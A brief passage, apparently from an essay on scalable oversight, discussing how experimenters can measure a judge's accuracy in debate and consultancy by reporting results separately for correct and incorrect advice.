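Debate has the most objective test, because experimenters can check the judge's verdict against an answer key. But the key doesn't determine how often the adviser should be wrong, which depends on the AI systems they expect to supervise. Experimenters can avoid choosing a single error rate by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, as Kenton and colleagues did for open consultancy. Readers can then work out which method would do better with an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, or 50%, provided the questions are similar.
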